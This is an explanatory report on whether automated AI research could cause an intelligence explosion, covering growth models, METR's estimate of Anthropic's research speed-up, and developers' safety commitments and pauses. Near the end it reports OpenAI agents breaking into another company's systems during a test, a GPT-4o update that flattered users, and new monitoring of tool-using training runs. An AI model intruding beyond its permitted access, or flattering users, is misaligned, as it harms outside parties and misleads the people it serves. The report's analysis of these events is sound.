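Researchers can save some compute by thinking harder. They can test only the most promising ideas, design each test more carefully, or run it on a small model instead of a large one. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Here it measures how easily research labor can replace compute. A standard formula for total research effort, F, is

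F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labor.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute and labor have equal weight, and labor rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30 times its old level. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or just under twice its old level.

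| σ | Research effort when labor rises 100-fold | Ceiling if labor keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

When σ is below 1, scarce compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are, though the cap can be high. If 20 million automated researchers replaced 5,000 people and σ were 0.8, research effort would rise about tenfold. This would be useful, but it would not cause an explosion, because the speed-up would fade as ideas got harder to find. With λ and β both at 1, and software doubling every 4.5 months beforehand, a single tenfold jump in effort would produce 15 months of progress in about six months, and then progress would return to its original pace.

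### What developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require at each level of σ. In the notation of the growth model, their conditions are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ) · λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is above 1, an explosion requires r > 1. If it is exactly 1, only labor's share of the returns counts toward that threshold. In that case, if compute and labor had equal weight, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress would slow down. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed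 team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labor with compute will respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute for each employee. Their estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, which means that developers used about six times as much compute per employee when wages doubled relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

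The answer reverses if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test them at close to full size. Compute is then best measured by how many such tests a developer can afford. The price of each test has risen faster than wages because the largest training runs have grown so much. Developers nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, probably because they can't do without it. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute this way, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

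More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model reduces the compute needed for experiments, but it also lets the developer train a more advanced model on the same chips, and the next experiments have to match that model. Small experiments help if their results carry over to large models. A developer that can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many tests, but Whitfill and Wu point out that this only raises the number of tests it can run at the start. To escape the limit, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave.

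The evidence is mixed on whether limited computing power and slow experiments could stop an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. A researcher who tested such innovations on one small model would have underrated most of them. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the method. An innovation that helps more at larger scales may show up as a trend across several small models, even if its effect on each is slight.

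The data behind both estimates of σ are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the version with full-size experiments, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, though the two figures may not count the same things. The more optimistic estimate of σ is also unstable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar in every test, but neither figure is clearly different from 1, the threshold that matters. Cunningham and colleagues,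 who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Developers already hold records that could settle much of the question of whether compute would limit an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they use for experiments, by type and over time, and how much they use to run AI systems that do research, for which no public data exist. They also ask for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior staff from senior staff. A developer could also count how many ideas that worked in small models still worked at full size. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials as well. Giving similar research teams different amounts of compute, for example, would show directly how far extra labor makes up for fewer experiments.

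### Cheaper AI labor and more able AI labor

Even if experiments didn't limit progress, the supply of AI labor might not grow in the way an explosion requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion requires rapid gains in both efficiency (more work per unit of compute) and capability (a larger share of research tasks), and that neither can make up for the other.

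If AI keeps getting cheaper but can do only half of the tasks in AI research, people have to do the rest. On the paper's central assumption about how well research tasks can replace one another, total research could then never exceed about six times what people would achieve alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. AI could also learn to do every task but get no cheaper to run. A developer with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000 would then still have the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers, and a workforce that doesn't grow can't keep progress accelerating while ideas get harder to find.

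The paper calculates a version of r for each kind of progress, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. It estimates r for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold, because AI has recently become about 2.5 times more efficient each year while research staff at the leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold.

The estimate for capability, 3.45, relies on the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of its growth to software. It uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. METR's 96 tasks may not resemble AI research closely. If real research contains more projects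 that last months, capability could be a tighter limit than the 3.45 estimate suggests.

The paper draws 200,000 combinations of plausible values for its inputs, and progress accelerates without limit in 49% of them. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. The paper warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. It would be most useful to learn how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates run from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. No explosion happens in the fifth of the combinations with the slowest efficiency gains, but one happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

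These calculations leave out the compute needed for experiments, so they can't answer Whitfill and Wu's question. They also assume that people always do some of the work, however little. If AI could do all of it, the limit set by human labor would disappear and only efficiency would matter.

### Hard-to-automate tasks and better chips

AI will probably improve some parts of AI development much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts total compute by 45%, out of a possible 50%. Nearly all the gain therefore comes early, and progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process. Some gains also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's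 capacity can at most double in speed.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The set of tasks left to people has to shrink quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They do not predict that this will happen. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

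Davidson and colleagues also drop the assumption that the stock of chips is fixed. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Feedback loops too weak to sustain themselves separately can then do so together. For growth to accelerate, a 1% improvement in a technology has to raise the amount of further improvement each month by more than 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises that amount by 0.7% in the same field and 0.4% in the other. Growth in either field alone would slow down. But if both improve by 1%, each gets a boost of 1.1%, and growth in both accelerates.

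In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. So even if scarce compute prevented a software-driven explosion, a broader one could follow. It would probably develop more slowly, because factories and data centers take years to build. Although software is the fastest feedback loop, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives it the lowest chance of sustaining accelerating progress alone, at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips.

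More chips would not automatically relieve a shortage of full-size experiments. A developer that doubled both its stock of chips and the size of its largest training run could run no more of these experiments than before. To test more ideas at full size, it would have to limit the size of its best model, which is hard when rivals are training bigger ones.

### Generation time

Generation time limits how often better AI can feed back into research. Ord starts from the growth equation for full automation, in which A′ is proportional to A^(1+λ−β) on a fixed stock of chips. A reaches infinity at a finite date if this exponent is above 1, which is equivalent to r, or λ/β, being above 1. The exponent usually differs from r. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and r is 1.5. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, so his r can't be compared directly with other writers' estimates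 of r.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this results from the choice of formula. He gives the example

A′ = A · log A

Here the growth rate, A′/A, is log A, so it rises as A rises. Log A itself grows exponentially, so it doubles at regular intervals, and each doubling squares A. If that happens once a year and A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. By the fifth year it has overtaken a quantity that also started at 10 and grew a millionfold every year. But each squaring still takes a year, so A never becomes infinite. Ord thinks AI research is unlikely to follow this exact equation. But he argues that growth of this general kind, faster than any exponential yet without a singularity, becomes the normal case once a model allows for generation time.

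He reasons that each trip around the loop adds a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if there are infinitely many trips before then. The generation time must therefore approach zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Halving it with every trip, as in Yudkowsky's illustration, is fast enough, even if each trip adds only the same small amount to A. If the trips instead take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. There is also no singularity if the generation time has a minimum, even one second, however much each trip adds.

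Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each loop of self-improvement takes. Some loops are extremely short, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around it, which can take seconds. But those tools are a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Training a better model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

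### A three-month training run

According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. The table shows what happens if automation can't shorten them. It uses the earlier example in which λ is 1.5, β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. In the last column, the automated researchers benefit from new software only once every three months, when a new model is ready.

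| Months | Software quality with instant feedback | Software quality with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 68 | 9.0 |
| 21 | Infinite (since month 20.5) | 17 |
| 24 | – | 37 |
| 30 | – | 412 |

Software progress still accelerates with the delay, though later and without a singularity. Software becomes 16 times better in about 21 months instead of 15, and by month 30 it is improving fourfold with each new model.

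Such growth requires each training run to bring a larger gain than the last. For software that doubles every 4.5 months, a tenfold speed-up means doubling about every two weeks. With one training run every three months, each model would then need software about a hundred times better than the last. If each run instead brought a steady fourfold gain, software would improve 256-fold a year, doubling about three times as often as it has recently, but progress would not accelerate further. Ord finds this sort of outcome quite plausible, with progress speeding up while automation shortens the generation time, holding at a fast but steady rate once that time can fall no further, and eventually levelling off.

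Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could partly avoid the wait for long training runs by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with a shorter run. But a developer that uses a gain in training efficiency to finish sooner can't also use it to train a better model. Nobody has direct evidence on how much either method could reduce the wait.

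Adding researchers may not shorten the wait either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The growth equation accounts for duplicated work through λ, but a constant λ implies that doubling the workforce brings the same proportional gain whether it starts at a thousand researchers or a billion. This assumption is a weak point in any forecast that begins with millions of new researchers.

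Ord recommends that governments consider requiring developers to report their generation times. Growth rates alone can be misleading. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that a singularity was coming, but growth could follow that pattern forever without one. He also warns that AI progress could be dangerous even without a singularity, because a steady tenfold speed-up could be enough.

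### Training data

A shortage of data could slow progress even if compute and time did not. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of online text and other material will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for models that are better than they are. Developers have partly avoided the problem in mathematics and programming by having models attempt tasks, checking the answers automatically and training the models on the results. Most work on algorithms may also reduce the need for data by helping models learn more from the data they have, according to earlier research that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

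AI research is fairly easy to check automatically, since an agent can change a training method and measure whether the resulting model improves. A data shortage, like the need for real-world testing, may therefore have more effect on which abilities accelerate than on whether any do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of models good at tasks where no clear test separates a good answer from a bad one. For example, a developer's models could make years of progress in programming within months but progress in biology only as fast as laboratory experiments allowed.

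## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually start from the point when AI does all AI research. AI already does some of this research at the leading developers, so any large effect should show up in how fast their models improve. The most thorough attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, took no payment from Anthropic, which gave METR's researchers access to internal data.

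### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A steady rise in the index goes with exponential growth in the length of the tasks models can complete. A straight line on METR's graph therefore already means fast progress, and acceleration means the line gets steeper.

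METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

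According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Earlier, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of that document and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The estimates of 2 and 1.97 both rely on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent.

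The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up in the same way. Anthropic's models also score close to full marks on a growing number of benchmarks, which then can't measure further gains. METR has a similar difficulty with publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested these models and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities useful in AI research are improving fast but becoming harder to measure.

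METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

One such factor, training models to reason at length before answering, could explain much more than METR allows. When OpenAI began this training in 2024, its models' rate of improvement roughly doubled and then held steady. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, why Anthropic's change in late 2025 couldn't be the same gain arriving later. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress since 2023 had accelerated, apparently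 because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning training would also help explain the lower figure across all developers, since OpenAI had already had its speed-up.

METR's staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, but they can't show it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors move faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but not the contents, so readers have to rely on its judgment. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. On the other hand, METR does not seem to have found what it hoped to find. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected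 a substantial acceleration.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to using agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024.

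Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half on other tasks, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If coding became eight times faster and nothing else changed, the same work would take about 56% of a week, so the researcher would get 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would only get twice as much done.

That researcher would also produce only 1.8 times as much code if each project still needed the same amount. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that the other work has sped up as well, or that people now use more code for each result, perhaps by running a quick test where they would once have thought the question through. Thomas Kwa of METR tried several standard economic models of this kind, and in all of them coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers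 (Kwa, 2026). The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, which may well be false, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's analysis suggests that a team might instead use easily produced code to test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a much larger gain in research labor. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

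1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If only software has sped up, its pace must have more than doubled for overall progress to double. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would now have to advance three times as fast.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments too. If labor and experiments are equally important, tripling research output on the same compute takes nine times as much labor.
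3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed to keep up the new pace grows over time.

Cotra's figure for the first two steps is between four and nine, and the third raises it to perhaps ten. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. The second step depends on how easily labor can replace compute. In the earlier example where σ was 0.5, no amount of extra labor could double research output. So if AI labor caused Anthropic's acceleration, and compute for experiments didn't also grow faster, scarce compute has limited research less so far than the pessimistic estimates imply.

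The staff's own reports are weak evidence for a number like ten. In a METR survey on AI use (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions (METR, 2026).

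A randomized trial would be better evidence, and METR ran one in early 2025. Experienced programmers working on open-source software took 20% longer when they used AI. METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and more people, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. They were probably the ones who benefited most from AI, so the trial would understate the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. The first trial is now too old to provide much evidence about current tools, and nobody has a good replacement for it.

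### What AI achieves alone

According to Chan and Huamani, METR understands that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. The pace of research could still have doubled, since people at Anthropic can choose the direction and leave much of the rest to Claude. This limit matters more for the explosion hypothesis, whose modern version assumes full automation.

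Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life", hints that AI might soon make such contributions. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's internal data on automation. In Todd's projection, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that AI will take over the hardest parts of the job as steadily as it took over the easier ones.

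### How strong the feedback would have to be

In a paper that first appeared in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help with AI research for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff, compute or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. A software-driven explosion requires it, but the acceleration could sustain itself and still be too slow to compress years of progress into months.

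They calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three quantities: the return to research effort (the r of earlier sections), how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when software improves. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

Measuring capability with Epoch AI's index, they find that this happens if each one-point gain makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% per point compounds to research that is 2.4 times as productive, while 15% compounds to four times.

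On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to cause an explosion, far more than the 10% to 20% that Naam's estimate implies. Feedback this strong can still speed up research a great deal. Each gain leads to another 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of two and a half times the original gain. If a developer's staff and chips kept growing as before, its software progress could therefore rise to about two and a half times its old pace and stay there. A doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic would be unsurprising even with the loop well below the threshold for an explosion.

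The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it has the same weakness as the surveys. In a METR note from July 2026, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The full paper says the return has been rising lately. A loop that was below the threshold for most of the past two years could cross it later, and an average over the whole period would be slow to show it.

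### A faster pace or a rising one

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and now stays where it is, the result will fall well short of an explosion, for which the pace would have to go on rising. A single year of data can hardly distinguish the two. Suppose an index had been going up by 15 points a year and then went up by 30:

| What happened | Points gained last year | Points gained in the coming year |
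|---|---|---|
| One model jumped 15 points ahead, and the pace stayed the same | 30 | 15 |
| The pace doubled and stayed there | 30 | 30 |
| The pace is doubling every year | 30 | 60 |

The dates and scores of individual models support a faster pace better than a jump alone, but they don't settle how much faster. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models that METR saw makes that case hard to maintain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a smaller increase in pace, to between 1.63 and 1.69 times the old pace, also fits well.

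It isn't clear from this evidence whether the pace is still rising. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, which would mean the pace is still rising. But dprkay warns that the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major reason for the acceleration, and a company can't double its supply of experts at will.

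Cotra's argument about easy ideas implies that AI could be contributing more each year even if the pace of progress is steady and the line on the graph stays straight. Suppose a developer had to double its research labor every year to keep software improving at a constant rate. At twice that rate, ideas would get harder to find twice as fast, so the developer would have to quadruple its research labor every year. If it still only doubled its staff each year, AI would have to double each researcher's productivity every year to sustain the faster pace for several years.

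Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, but outsiders can still see one limit, which is that developers can't keep increasing their use of AI so fast. Some of the recent gain may have come from that increase as well as from better AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, nearly four times the level of early July. That is about $150,000 over a working year, and four more doublings would bring it to $2.4 million. By mid-August, according to dprkay, the researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile was using about $7,500 a day. Even if the real cost to the company is a tenth of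 that, dprkay expects room for only a few more doublings before the expense becomes unsustainable.

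## What developers did when safety and speed conflicted

Since 2023, AI developers have dropped precautions that would have delayed a model, rewritten the rules that required them, and in other cases accepted the delay. Pressure from competition to neglect safety would lead them to do the first two, while a market that rewards safety would lead them to accept delays more often. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they disclose more than most of their rivals.

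### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year. If its stock of compute grew as fast, the promised amount would have been about 5% of the stock by July 2024 and 1.5% by July 2025.

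OpenAI closed the team after ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never gave it anything close to 20%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it was integrating the team into the rest of its research.

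OpenAI has not published how much compute the team received, so estimates of the shortfall depend on anonymous sources. However, Leike complained under his own name, and he was in a position to know. In August 2024, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of compute for safety efforts across the whole company. That category is much broader than research on controlling superintelligence, and a developer could meet much of the commitment with work it would have done anyway.

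### How long developers test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same month that the team's leaders left. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some safety staff had felt pressured to finish new tests for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It later published an assessment rating GPT-4o medium risk, which was low enough for release under its own rules. The staff's complaint was therefore that a week was too short to trust the result, not that OpenAI had ignored a bad one.

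In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, but such tests may miss problems that nobody thought to test for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

More recent figures are scarce. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), two developers told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before their latest release was between two and three weeks. Nobody has published comparable figures for a series of models, so it isn't possible to calculate how much testing time has fallen across the industry.

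Longer testing would not have prevented every mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it went ahead because its other tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their initial approval of a faulty model weakens the argument that customers reward safety.

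### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. In October 2024 it added an exception under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

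In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the promise. Under the new terms, quoted by Axios, it will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

Anthropic took rivals into account in both versions, but the earlier exception applied only if a rival was behaving dangerously. The new clause depends on Anthropic's own position in the race, and Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant. A developer level with its competitors has no duty to delay under such a clause, however dangerous its model is.

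Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. The reviewers for his institute's index want Anthropic to reverse the change. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

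Anthropic can reply that a promise it would not keep gives the public false assurance. It is not known to have broken the original promise, or to have continued under the new terms when the old ones would have made it stop. It also still showed some restraint. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and offered the public a successor with more safeguards in June 2026. It presumably lost sales by waiting. But outsiders could check whether the company kept its original promise, whereas under the new terms they have to trust its managers' judgment about how large its lead is.

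### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been even harder to apply. Anthropic is supposed to notice and tell people when its models reach the threshold, but doing so invites calls to slow down.

Before the dispute over the August report, METR had already found problems with the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey question as a negative answer. More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

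Anthropic updated its threshold for the automation of AI research before its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and lists the change. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but the private one was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

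In November, METR published its full review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, so Anthropic could announce this without conceding that METR was right about the July models.

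Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a developer near a threshold of 2 has considerable freedom to choose which side it is on. Anthropic's best guess was below 2, and it did not hide a danger that METR considered serious. But it gave the public a more confident answer than it gave METR. Readers know this only because Anthropic let METR see the private version and publish its disagreement.

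Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes other parts of the August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so. Mowshowitz also found it odd that Anthropic had left hacking out of the main dangers it assessed, even though the danger of hacking had stopped work at its largest rival that summer.

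### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

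The restrictions that followed went well beyond one model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let some of these resume under stricter isolation. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many of the runs involving Astra were still on hold, so some work was delayed for longer than two weeks.

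OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring its models more closely took about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. The company acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

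Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It tested whether OpenAI would keep a published promise, because stopping was expensive and the company could have avoided it by deciding that Astra fell short of the Critical level. OpenAI kept the promise and acted before it knew for certain that the model had crossed the threshold, which is the cautious way to read such a rule.

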